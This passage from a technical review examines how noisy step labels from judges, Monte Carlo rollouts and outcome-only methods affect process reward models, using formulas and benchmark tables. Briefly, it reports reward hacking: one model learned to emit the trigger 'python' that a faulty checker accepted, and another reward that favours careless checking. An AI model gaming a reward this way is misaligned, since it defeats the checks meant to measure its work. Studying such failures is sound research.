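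The overall rate of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much they harm a student, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, while the student learns systematic ones. An answer-aware judge's mistakes are systematic, since it misses far more errors in traces that end in the right answer.

### Three models of label noise

Let $u$ stand for what the student sees when it scores a step: the problem and the trace up to that step. No student can tell every pair of steps apart, so let $q(u)$ be the share of correct steps among those that look the same to it. With $y$ for the true label and $c$ for the judge's label, the two error rates are

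$$\alpha(u) = P(c=1 \mid y=0, u), \qquad \beta(u) = P(c=0 \mid y=1, u).$$

The first is the false-positive rate and the second is the false-negative rate. As Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show, the share of these steps that receive a positive label is then

$$\tilde q(u) = \big(1-\beta(u)\big)\,q(u) + \alpha(u)\,\big(1-q(u)\big).$$

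A student that minimises cross-entropy loss on the judge's labels will estimate $\tilde q(u)$, but the developer wants $q(u)$. The gap between them depends on the noise. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three noise models.

| Noise model | Error rates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $\alpha = \beta = \varepsilon$ for every step | A faulty program flips one label in ten at random |
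| Depends on the true class | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants but can differ | A lenient judge passes 30% of wrong steps and fails 10% of correct ones, whatever the steps contain |
| Depends on the example | $\alpha(u)$ and $\beta(u)$ vary from step to step | A judge misses more errors in geometry than in arithmetic |

Uniform noise with $\varepsilon$ below one half pulls every estimate towards one half but never across it, so a student that passes steps with a score above 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would without noise. Class-dependent noise changes the value of $q$ at which the score reaches 0.5. For the lenient judge, $\tilde q = 0.3 + 0.6q$ reaches 0.5 when $q$ is only one third, so the student will pass some steps that are more likely wrong than right. The order of the scores stays the same, so a developer who knows the two rates can fix the problem by raising the threshold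 to 0.6.

Example-dependent noise can also change the order of the scores. Suppose 90% of the steps of one kind are correct, but the judge flips 40% of their labels in both directions. The student will score them at $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. If 70% of the steps of another kind are correct and the judge labels them perfectly, they will score 0.70, so best-of-N selection would pick the worse steps. Menon and colleagues prove that this noise does not change decisions at a threshold of 0.5, because the flip rate for each kind of step is the same in both directions and below one half. At any other threshold, a developer would need to know the flip rate for each example.

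They also prove that the order is preserved under a broad class of example-dependent noise in which, roughly, labels flip most often where the true label is most in doubt. This fits a human annotator who makes mistakes on borderline cases reasonably well. It fits a judge whose verdict depends on the solution's final answer less well, because a plainly invalid step can still lead to the right answer and may then be labeled valid.

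### Where the judge's misses fall

A physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, in which eight judges read the same traces with and without a certified answer, shows the pattern. The paper doesn't report the number of misses for each group of traces, but the averages over the judges imply it.

For the 24 correct-answer error traces, the average recall is the recall for each type of error, weighted by the number of traces of that type. Without the answer it is

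$$\frac{8(0.453) + 7(0.446) + 7(0.571) + 2(0.875)}{24} \approx 0.521,$$

so the average judge missed about 11.5 of the 24. With the certified answer, the same calculation gives a recall of 0.4375 and 13.5 misses. Across all 107 erroneous traces, the share missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, or from about 41 traces to 18. Subtraction gives the misses among the 83 wrong-answer traces.

| | Traces | Missed, blind | Missed, certified |
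|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 83 | 29.5 (36%) | 4.2 (5%) |
| Right answer, with an error | 24 | 11.5 (48%) | 13.5 (56%) |
| All erroneous traces | 107 | 41.0 (38%) | 17.7 (17%) |
| Share of misses with a right answer | | 28% | 76% |

The noise depends on the outcome in both columns, possibly because errors that leave the answer intact are harder to spot in either case. But the gap between the two miss rates grows from 12 percentage points to 51 when the judge knows the answer. The experiment with false certificates confirms that agreement between the answers itself affects the labels.

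The share rises from 28% to 76% mainly because the judges missed far fewer errors in wrong-answer traces. The increase in misses among the 24 traces is small and uncertain, and if those misses had stayed at 11.5, they would still make up 73% of the total.

The answer-aware labels look much better by overall error rate. The average judge also wrongly flagged about 45 of the 130 clean traces when it didn't know the answer and 32 when it did. Counting both false alarms and misses, it was wrong on 36% of all 237 traces when it didn't know the answer and 21% when it did.

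A developer who tries to collect sound examples by keeping only right-answer traces that the judge passes will remove few of the flawed ones, whether or not the judge knows the certified answer. Before any judging, 24 of the 154 right-answer traces (15.6%) contain an error. Among those that the average judge passes, 11.9% contain an error when the judge doesn't have the certified answer, and 12.1% when it does.

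### What the student learns from a wrong step

The student never sees the outcome, so it might seem that noise tied to the outcome would look random to it. However, the student can often predict the outcome from the steps so far. Let $V(u)$ be the chance that a trace containing the wrong step still ends in the right answer, which is the value that a value model estimates. Suppose also that the judge's miss rate depends only on the outcome and that it locates every error it notices. A wrong step then receives a positive label at a rate of

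$$\alpha(u) \approx 0.05\,\big(1-V(u)\big) + 0.56\,V(u).$$

With enough data, the student's score for a wrong step will approach this number, which rises with the step's value. The judge's labels are meant to measure validity, but because of its mistakes they are partly an estimate of value.

Under this formula, a wrong step gets more positive labels than negative ones once $V(u)$ exceeds about 0.88. For a blind judge, the rate of positive labels rises only from 0.36 to 0.48, so it stays below one half. That difference is only weakly supported, because the rates of 0.48 without the answer and 0.56 with it come from the same 24 traces. The slopes, about 0.51 with the answer and 0.12 without it, are better established.

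These rates are for subtle errors in very hard physics. A competent judge will usually notice the error of cancelling the sixes in 16/64, whatever the final answer. Even if the judge misses it, one misleading trace does little harm, because a student that has learned to recognise digit-cancelling will treat 16/64 and 12/24 as the same kind of step, and most such cancellations give wrong answers. If one in ten works, $V(u)$ is 0.1 and only about 10% of the labels will be positive.

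The remaining errors, such as a missing condition, an unjustified claim of symmetry or a false side remark, rarely affect the answer, whichever problem they appear in. Traces with wrong answers therefore can't supply enough negative labels to outweigh the positive ones.

### Why uniform noise mostly slows learning

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how uniform noise affects the training updates of a PRM that scores reasoning about images. It models the student as a logistic regression, which represents each step as a vector $\phi$ and applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the entries to get a probability $r$. If the label is $c$, the gradient of the loss is $(r-c)\,\phi$, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

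Now give the student the ideal weights, so that $r = q$, and ask how large the gradients still are. With clean labels, the average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2 = q(1-q)\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

This is zero for a step that is certainly right or certainly wrong and greatest for one with even odds. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a positive label has probability $p = q + \varepsilon(1-2q)$. The gradient is then $(q-1)\phi$ with probability $p$ and $q\phi$ with probability $1-p$, so

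$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde g\|^2 = \big(p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big)\|\phi\|^2 = \big((1-4\varepsilon)\,q(1-q) + \varepsilon\big)\,\|\phi\|^2.$$

Label errors multiply the part that depends on the step by $1-4\varepsilon$ and add a constant $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a certainly wrong step contributes $0.1\|\phi\|^2$ instead of nothing, while a step with even odds still contributes $0.25\|\phi\|^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, every step contributes $0.25\|\phi\|^2$, whether or not the student has anything to learn from it.

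Li and colleagues derive this for noisy updates under symmetric noise, with independent flips at one constant rate below one half. They acknowledge that the real rate varies from step to step, but assume a constant rate to get an explicit formula. The result therefore can't be applied unchanged to a judge that treats right-answer and wrong-answer traces differently.

Under uniform noise, the average gradient for a certainly wrong step is $-\varepsilon\phi$ at the ideal weights, so training raises the student's score from 0 until it reaches $\varepsilon$. This score is less confident than it should be but still well below one half. Under outcome-dependent noise, the score rises to $\alpha(u)$ instead, so two equally wrong steps end up with different scores, and a score can settle on the wrong side of the threshold.

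Experiments with random reward errors in reinforcement learning fit this picture. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs, which they scored with unit tests. With probability $p$, they inverted all the test results for a whole group of attempts at one problem. The training method compares the attempts within a group, so an inversion reverses the sign of every comparison, $A$. On average the model receives

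$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A,$$

which has the right sign for $p < 0.5$. The average validation score stayed within one point of the clean score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by two points at 30%. Confidence intervals allow somewhat larger losses. From 40% the drop was substantial.

The researchers drew new random inversions each time a problem came up, which they note doesn't model a checker that keeps making the same mistakes. When they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. These are single runs, and the two judges differ in both how often they err and which errors they make.

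*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In one experiment the review describes, a model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python".

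That collapse happened because the model learned to produce the trigger. A student PRM can't do this because it trains on a fixed set of traces. Its label errors are more like errors tied to particular inputs, which a model can't bring about. In the review, such errors reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. A PRM with learned blind spots becomes a more serious problem once another model trains against its scores.

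### Why more data doesn't remove it

Zhu and colleagues measure how much a noisy label is worth at each example. With two classes, their relative signal strength is

$$M(u) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde q(u) - \tfrac12}{q(u) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

Under uniform noise, the signal strength is $1-2\varepsilon$ everywhere. Under the answer-aware rates above, a step that is certainly wrong and always ruins the answer has a signal strength of $(0.05-0.5)/(0-0.5) = 0.9$. If a certainly wrong step never affects the answer, $\tilde q$ is 0.56, so the fraction is negative and the signal strength is 0.

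Suppose that at most a share $\delta$ of the examples have a signal strength of $\kappa$ or less, and that there are $n$ noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues prove that on the hardest problems of this kind, any learning method will make more errors than the best possible classifier, by at least

$$\frac{\delta}{2} + \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}.$$

The last term shrinks as the developer adds data. With 20% uniform noise, $\kappa$ can be close to 0.6, so roughly $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels make up for the noise. The term $\delta/2$ doesn't depend on $n$. If the labels for 4% of the examples point the wrong way, then in the worst case the student makes at least two percentage points of avoidable errors, however many traces it trains on.

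More sophisticated training won't avoid this problem either. For large $n$, ordinary training that ignores the noise already comes within about a factor of two of the lower bound, provided the model can represent the pattern in the noisy labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar result, with a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that noisy labels aren't enough without some clean ones or strong assumptions about the data.

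Both bounds describe the worst case. A real student can do better if it generalizes from errors that make the final answer wrong to similar errors that don't. The bounds rule out a guarantee that a student will avoid its judge's biases, but they don't show that every student will learn every bias.

There is also some evidence that much of the data used to train a PRM adds few useful labels. When Li and colleagues trained two models on a random quarter of 565,000 traces with Monte Carlo labels instead of the full set, F1 scores fell only from 65.1 to 63.4 and from 65.6 to 64.4. They attribute the small loss to noisy gradients in the full set, though much of the data may instead be repetitive.

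### One correction for each class isn't enough

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, a developer can solve the noise formula for the true share:

$$q = \frac{\tilde q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

Many standard corrections for noisy labels rely on this idea. They estimate one error rate for each class, for instance from a small set of human labels, and undo the average distortion. The physics verdicts are an example where the rates aren't constant. Each trace counts as one example, with a true label of 1 if it is clean. On average, the answer-aware judges pass 16.5% of the erroneous traces and flag 24.3% of the clean ones, so $\alpha = 0.165$, $\beta = 0.243$ and the denominator is 0.592.

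| Traces | Share passed by the judge | After correction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.757 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.050 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Right answer, with an error | 0.563 | 0.67 | 0 |

The correction works for the clean traces but makes the estimates for both other groups worse. It gives the wrong-answer traces a negative share, which is impossible. It also raises the estimate for the correct-answer error traces from 0.563 to 0.67, further from the true value of 0, because it uses a false-positive rate of 16.5% when the rate for this group is 56%.

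Gupta and Joshi explain that in reinforcement learning, the denominator $1-\alpha-\beta$ is the factor by which a checker's errors weaken the learning signal, if those errors depend only on whether the response is correct. The certified answer raises this quantity from 0.27 to 0.59 over all the physics traces, but only from 0.18 to 0.19 within the right-answer traces. A developer who calculates one pair of rates for the whole dataset would conclude that the labels had become twice as informative, but almost none of the improvement applies to traces whose answer is right.

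Estimating separate rates for right-answer and wrong-answer traces would remove this mistake, but it would require many more human labels for the rarer group. The rates would still vary within that group, because the judges missed some types of error more often than others.

### Late flags

So far, we have counted the judge as correct if it flagged a trace that contained an error. But the student learns from step labels, and flagging the wrong step produces wrong labels. Suppose a ten-step trace has its first error in step 4, steps 5 to 10 rely on step 4, and the final answer is wrong. The developer cuts each trace after the first step that the judge flags.

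| Step | Correct labels | Judge flags step 8 | Judge flags nothing | Judge flags step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no label |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no label |
| 5–7 | no label | 1 | 1 | no label |
| 8 | no label | 0 | 1 | no label |
| 9–10 | no label | no label | 1 | no label |

If the first error is at step 4 but the judge flags step 8, step 4 gets a false-positive label, and steps 5 to 7 get positive labels that correctly labeled data wouldn't contain. Whether those three labels count as false depends on the rule for steps after an error, but all three steps build on a mistake. In general, when the first error is at step $j$ and the judge flags a later step $k$, the $k-j$ steps from $j$ to $k-1$ get positive labels, which is four steps here. If the judge flags nothing, seven steps get positive labels, so a late flag does less damage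 than a miss, but much more than counting it as a "detected" error suggests.

The label of 0 on step 8 is doubtful too. The step may be a perfectly good inference from a false premise. The loss for this trace should be

$$-\log\big(r_1 r_2 r_3 (1-r_4)\big), \quad \text{but it becomes} \quad -\log\big(r_1 r_2 \cdots r_7 (1-r_8)\big).$$

Training then raises the score of the step that contains the error and lowers the score of a step that inherits it.

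Late flags became more common when the judges knew the answer, which offset much of the fall in misses. In both cases, the first wrong step would receive a positive label. The share of erroneous traces with this labeling error fell from 59.2% to 51.2% when the judges had the certified answer, or from about 63 of the 107 traces to 55. That is a reduction of about 13%, compared with 57% for misses alone.

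When a judge flags an error too early, a correct step gets a false-negative label and the real error gets no label, because the cut comes before it. All these shares are averages over weak and strong judges on very hard questions, so a strong judge should do far better on school mathematics.

Many of the late flags are also well away from the error. When Yeadon and colleagues counted flags one step away from the right place as correct, the judges' scores in the certified condition rose by 13.9 percentage points, less than the 18.5 points that randomly placed flags would have gained.

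Late placement also depends on the outcome. In the certified condition, the judges placed about 37 flags late. They flagged only about 10.5 of the correct-answer error traces, so at least 26 of the late flags must be in wrong-answer traces. In correct-answer traces, the judges more often passed every step. A student trained on both kinds of trace gets positive labels on many first errors in each, often because the flag came late in wrong-answer traces and because there was no flag in correct-answer ones. A single false-positive rate would not distinguish these two problems.

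## Other sources of step labels compared with an answer-aware judge

An answer-aware judge uses both the reference answer $a^*$ and what it can infer from the steps. Most other sources of step labels use only one of these.

| Where the label comes from | Uses $a^*$ | Checks the step itself |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the trace beside the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A model finishes the trace many times, and a program counts right answers | Yes | No |
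| A program splits an outcome reward model's score over the steps | Yes | No |
| A model checks the steps and then predicts the outcome | Only to compute rewards | Yes |
| A model rates every possible position of the first error | No | Yes |
| A theorem prover tests each step | No | Yes |
| A program inserts the error into a sound trace | No | Yes |

The crudest way to turn outcomes into step labels is to copy the outcome to every step. Every step of the marble trace would then get a 1, and a trace that goes wrong only in its last line would get 0s throughout. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes FreePRM, which starts from provisional labels based on whether the final answer is correct. Other methods estimate how much each step changes the chance of a right answer.

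### Monte Carlo labels

A Monte Carlo label for step $t$ depends on how often a language model, the completer, reaches the reference answer when it finishes the trace from there $N$ times. If ending $j$ gives the answer $a_j$, the soft label is

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

The hard label is 1 if $Q_t > 0$ and 0 if $Q_t = 0$. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer. They trained on hard labels so that they could use ordinary language-model training, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". They acknowledged that their definition of a good step adds noise but found that the labels still produced a useful PRM.

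If the completer can reduce fractions, all eight endings reach 1/4 whether they start after step 1 or after step 3 of the marble trace. Then $Q_1 = Q_3 = 8/8$, and step 3 passes because the calculation doesn't test whether cancelling the sixes is valid. If the fraction were 12/24, most endings would keep the wrong answer that comes from cancelling the 2s. But if just one of the eight started again and found 1/2, $Q_3$ would be 1/8 and the hard label would still be 1.

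Let $p$ be the chance that a single ending reaches the right answer. The chance of a positive hard label is then

$$P(\text{label} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $N = 8$ and $p = 0.1$, a wrong step that the completer recovers from one time in ten passes 57% of the time, and a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer solves it one time in ten fails 43% of the time. Doubling $N$ to 16 reduces the second error to 19% but raises the first to 81%, so a larger sample reduces one error only by increasing the other. These labels measure validity only if $p$ is zero after every wrong step and well above zero after every correct one.

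When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of endings that must succeed for a step to count as correct from 1/8 to 7/8, their student models got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions. They recommend counting a step as correct if any ending succeeds.

The method also takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step trace needs 80 endings at eight per step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number with a binary search for the first error. The completer continues from the middle step. If any ending is right, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. Ten steps then take about four rounds. But if even one ending reaches the right answer despite an earlier error, the search moves to the wrong half and counts all the steps before the midpoint as correct.

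### The Qwen comparison of label sources

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared Monte Carlo labels with labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on the same 860,000 responses. They also trained students on the open *Math-Shepherd* data and on about 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The best-of-8 column gives each student's average accuracy on seven benchmarks when it chose among eight solutions.

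| Labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| 72B judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The judge's prompt in this experiment, given in Appendix C of the paper, contains the problem and the solution in numbered paragraphs, but no reference answer. The judge must analyze each paragraph in turn, stop at the first error, and finish with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The experiment compares this judge's labels with labels that use the answer but don't check the steps, so it doesn't test an answer-aware judge. The only labels in the table from people who could see the answer are the human ones from PRM800K.

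The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third as many training samples as the model trained on the judge's labels. Some of that lead may come from the traces, because PRM800K contains different solutions, all to MATH problems and most with wrong answers. Only the comparison between the two Qwen rows isolates the effect of the labels.

Those two students made opposite mistakes on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, the Monte Carlo student passed only 41.3% of the sound traces and located 12.7% of the first errors, while the judge's student passed 97.1% and located 24.7%. One explanation for the Monte Carlo student's low pass rate, based on the formula above, is that the completer often fails on hard problems, so many correct steps get a 0. On the easy problems of GSM8K, where the completer rarely fails, the Monte Carlo student had the higher F1, 74.0 against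 60.9.

Labels from an answer-aware judge might have trained a better student than the blind judge's labels did. Any gain would probably be on wrong-answer traces, where the blind judge's student was weakest, because the reference answer helped Yeadon and colleagues' judges mainly on those traces.

In best-of-8 selection, the student trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels came first, ahead of the one trained on human labels, although the student trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data came last. The first result is plausible because the grader checks only the final answer, which is what Monte Carlo labels predict. The margins are also small, and taking the most common answer beat all four students, with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues got better selections from Monte Carlo students by using only the last step's score, and from the others by multiplying the scores or taking the minimum. This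 is also consistent with a Monte Carlo student estimating value, because its last estimate would already account for the earlier steps.

The difference is largest on traces that contain an error but reach the correct answer, like the marble one. On such traces in *ProcessBench*, the student trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error 3.8% of the time, averaged across the four parts, compared with 38.2% for the student trained on human labels.

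### StepWiser: changes in the success rate

A hard Monte Carlo label ignores whether a step made success more or less likely. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) label a step by comparing the success rates before and after it. Their simpler rule gives a positive label if

$$\frac{Q_t}{Q_{t-1}} > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold such as 0.8. The other rule uses $B_t = 1 - (1-Q_t)^n$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, and gives a positive label if

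$$Q_t + \alpha\,(B_t - B_{t-1}) > 0.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the change counts. The table shows the rules applied with $\gamma = 0.8$, $n = 4$ and $\alpha = 1$, where the values of $n$ and $\alpha$ are illustrative.

| Success rate before and after the step | Any success | Ratio rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% to 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% to 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
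| 5% to 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% to 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both new rules catch the mistake in the third row, even though a right answer is still possible after it, just unlikely. The fourth row could be the next step, which builds on that mistake but passes because it doesn't lower the chance of a right answer any further. Step 3 of the marble trace belongs in the last row, so it passes too.

Changes in success rate therefore locate an error only if the error lowers the rate and correct steps don't. A correct step can lower the rate by starting on a difficult but valid route. The measured rate can also fall by chance. Xiong and colleagues used 16 endings per step. If the true rate is 50% both before and after a harmless step, the measured ratio of the rate after to the rate before will be 0.8 or less roughly a quarter of the time.

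They first taught the solution-writing model to divide its reasoning into larger, self-contained chunks, which cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even so, labelling solutions to 40,000 problems took about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors. A model then learned to judge each chunk from the problem and the reasoning so far. It wrote an analysis and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded it with 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. For comparison, Xiong and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same labels. These are the *ProcessBench* scores for the 7-billion-parameter models:

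| Label rule | Classifier | Judge trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Combined | 39.7 | 61.9 |

The better label rules added about seven or eight points to the judge's score but barely changed the classifier's score or lowered it. Most of the improvement came from the way the model learned. With ratio labels, the judge scored 60.5. It scored 47.9 when it gave its verdict without an analysis, and also 47.9 when it was trained on unbalanced data, in which 56.5% of the labels were positive. A model that writes out an analysis can use mathematics from its earlier training, and may need the labels mainly to learn when its own checks are reliable.

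### Implicit PRMs

An implicit PRM gets its step scores from a model trained only on outcomes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. One, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while the other, $\pi$, learns. The reward for a whole trace $y$ is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the reward for traces with right answers and lowers it for the others, as with any outcome reward model. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

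$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})}.$$

These terms are the step scores. To see what they measure, let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ of them. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_t\right].$$

In the proof, the quantity inside the expectation is $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Averaging it over the endings that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ might write cancels each ending's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the probabilities under $\pi$ add up to 1, so only the ratio for the first $t$ steps remains. So $q_t$ summarizes the outcome rewards of all possible endings, and $r_t = q_t - q_{t-1}$ is the change that step $t$ makes.

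This summary lies between the average reward of the endings, which a soft Monte Carlo label estimates, and their maximum, which a hard label estimates. The constant $\beta$ sets its position between them, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. At this setting, if the reward were exactly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a quarter of the endings were right, $q_t$ would be about 0.93, much closer to the hard label of 1 than to the soft label of 0.25. Yuan and colleagues argue that a position between the two can correct the errors of both, because soft labels underestimate value when the completer is weak and hard labels overestimate it.

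The formula for $q_t$ holds for any $\pi$, including one that has learned nothing, whose step scores are all zero. The scores become informative only if the model learns to predict outcomes well, and even then they measure value. The training data give a target only for the sum of the scores, so to divide it correctly among the steps, the model has to generalize from many traces in which similar steps led to different outcomes. Cancelling the sixes does not change the chance of a right answer, so a perfectly trained implicit PRM would score that step near zero, like any other harmless step.

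The implicit PRM is attractive because it takes little computation. Collecting step labels by the *Math-Shepherd* method took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model, yet the implicit PRM selected better solutions on MATH. Adding Monte Carlo step labels to its training brought no further gain, which is understandable if both sources estimate the same thing. Implicit PRMs have done less well at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two public ones, EurusPRM-Stage1 and Stage2, on *ProcessBench*, and both scored about 31.

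### TIPS: rewarding only the outcome verdict

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) also train only on outcomes, but get very different results. In their method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a model reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them in writing, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't directly affect the reward, but when the prediction is correct, reinforcement learning makes the whole output more likely, including the reasoning and the step labels.

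Training on 3,200 traces raised the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking on *ProcessBench* from 60.3 to 85.2. The best earlier PRM in the comparison, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. The next table compares methods that start from the related Qwen3-4B-Instruct and use only outcome labels. AutoPSV trains an outcome model and labels steps by the changes in that model's confidence.

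| Method | Traces | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no further training | 0 | 63.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |

Both older methods scored below the untrained judge, which could at least reason about the steps. When Fan and colleagues had the model give its labels without reasoning first, TIPS raised its score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when the model reasoned first.

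They also explain when outcome rewards should teach a model about steps. Let $D$ be the outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it reasons. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $P_e$ is the rate of wrong outcome predictions, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The information that the reasoning contains about the steps is then at least

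$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The right-hand side is large when the model can't immediately predict the outcome, its final predictions are accurate, and the step labels nearly determine the outcome. An answer-aware model violates the first condition because it can compare the solution's last line with $a^*$. $H(D \mid R)$ is then close to zero, and the bound guarantees nothing. The reference answer is therefore useful to TIPS only if the model isn't given it.

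Traces that contain an error but still reach the correct answer violate the last condition. *ProcessBench* gives a rough estimate of the size of the violation. Half of its traces end correctly, so the outcome starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Every sound trace ends correctly, but so do 521 of the 2,221 erroneous ones, so knowing only whether a trace contains an error leaves about 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the position of the error and the text of the problem would reduce this.

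The reward can even discourage good checking. Suppose the model checks the marble trace twice. The first time, it faults step 3 and concludes that the answer must be wrong. The second time, it accepts every step and calls the answer right. Only the second, careless attempt earns the reward. An attempt that faulted step 3 and then confirmed 1/4 by a valid method would earn the same reward. The score of 85.2 doesn't show how often this matters, because a model can miss all 521 such traces and still score 88.8.

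A model might also succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, so Fan and colleagues tested whether better problem-solving could explain the gains. Ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems left the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model at 62.8 on *ProcessBench*. A much larger Qwen3 model that solved more competition problems scored 80.3, below the smaller model trained with TIPS. In a human check of 60 traces, the Instruct version located the first error in 47 and correctly explained it in 38 of those.

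Learning to predict outcomes doesn't automatically make a model better at judging steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at predicting outcomes, but its *ProcessBench* score peaked early and then fell, perhaps because it had found a shortcut. On tasks for tool-using agents, TIPS raised the average rate of finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. Agents often fail because they never take a necessary action, which leaves no wrong step to find.

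Xiong and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that direct step labels give a much richer signal than outcomes, because their best StepWiser judge scored 61.9 and RL-TANGO, an earlier system trained on outcomes, scored 43.9. TIPS shows that outcomes alone can be enough for a model that already reasons well. But StepWiser started from Qwen2.5-7B, the size and family for which TIPS was unstable, so step labels may still be worth producing for weaker models.

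### Labels from a model's own probabilities

The method of *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, called uPRM, needs neither answers nor labels. It relies on the probabilities $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ that a language model gives to a plus and a minus sign after step $t$. The score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+,$$

and for a trace without errors it is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 after the four marble steps. An error at step 3 then has a total probability of $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \approx 0.26$, and no error has $0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.54$, so the method passes the trace. If the model were more suspicious of step 3, the right final answer wouldn't count against that suspicion directly. The model can still read 1/4 in the trace, however,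 and may find it familiar.

Scoring each trace separately gives poor results, so uPRM scores about 13 at a time, one after another in the same prompt. The earlier traces and their proposed labels act as examples for the later ones. However, the joint score can become very high if every trace gets the same label, such as "no error" or "error in step 1". uPRM penalizes this, but only once more than about three quarters of the batch has one of those two labels.

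To train a PRM on the joint score, the researchers used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the traces of PRM800K without their labels.

| ProcessBench F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, one trace at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| uPRM | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The average of 48.4 is slightly above that of the student the Qwen team trained on a judge's labels (46.5) and below that of the one it trained on human labels (56.5), but both students started from a smaller model specialized in mathematics. The baseline in the table is also weak for a judge because it can't write any analysis. On Omni-MATH, uPRM located 34% of the first errors and passed only 48% of the sound traces.

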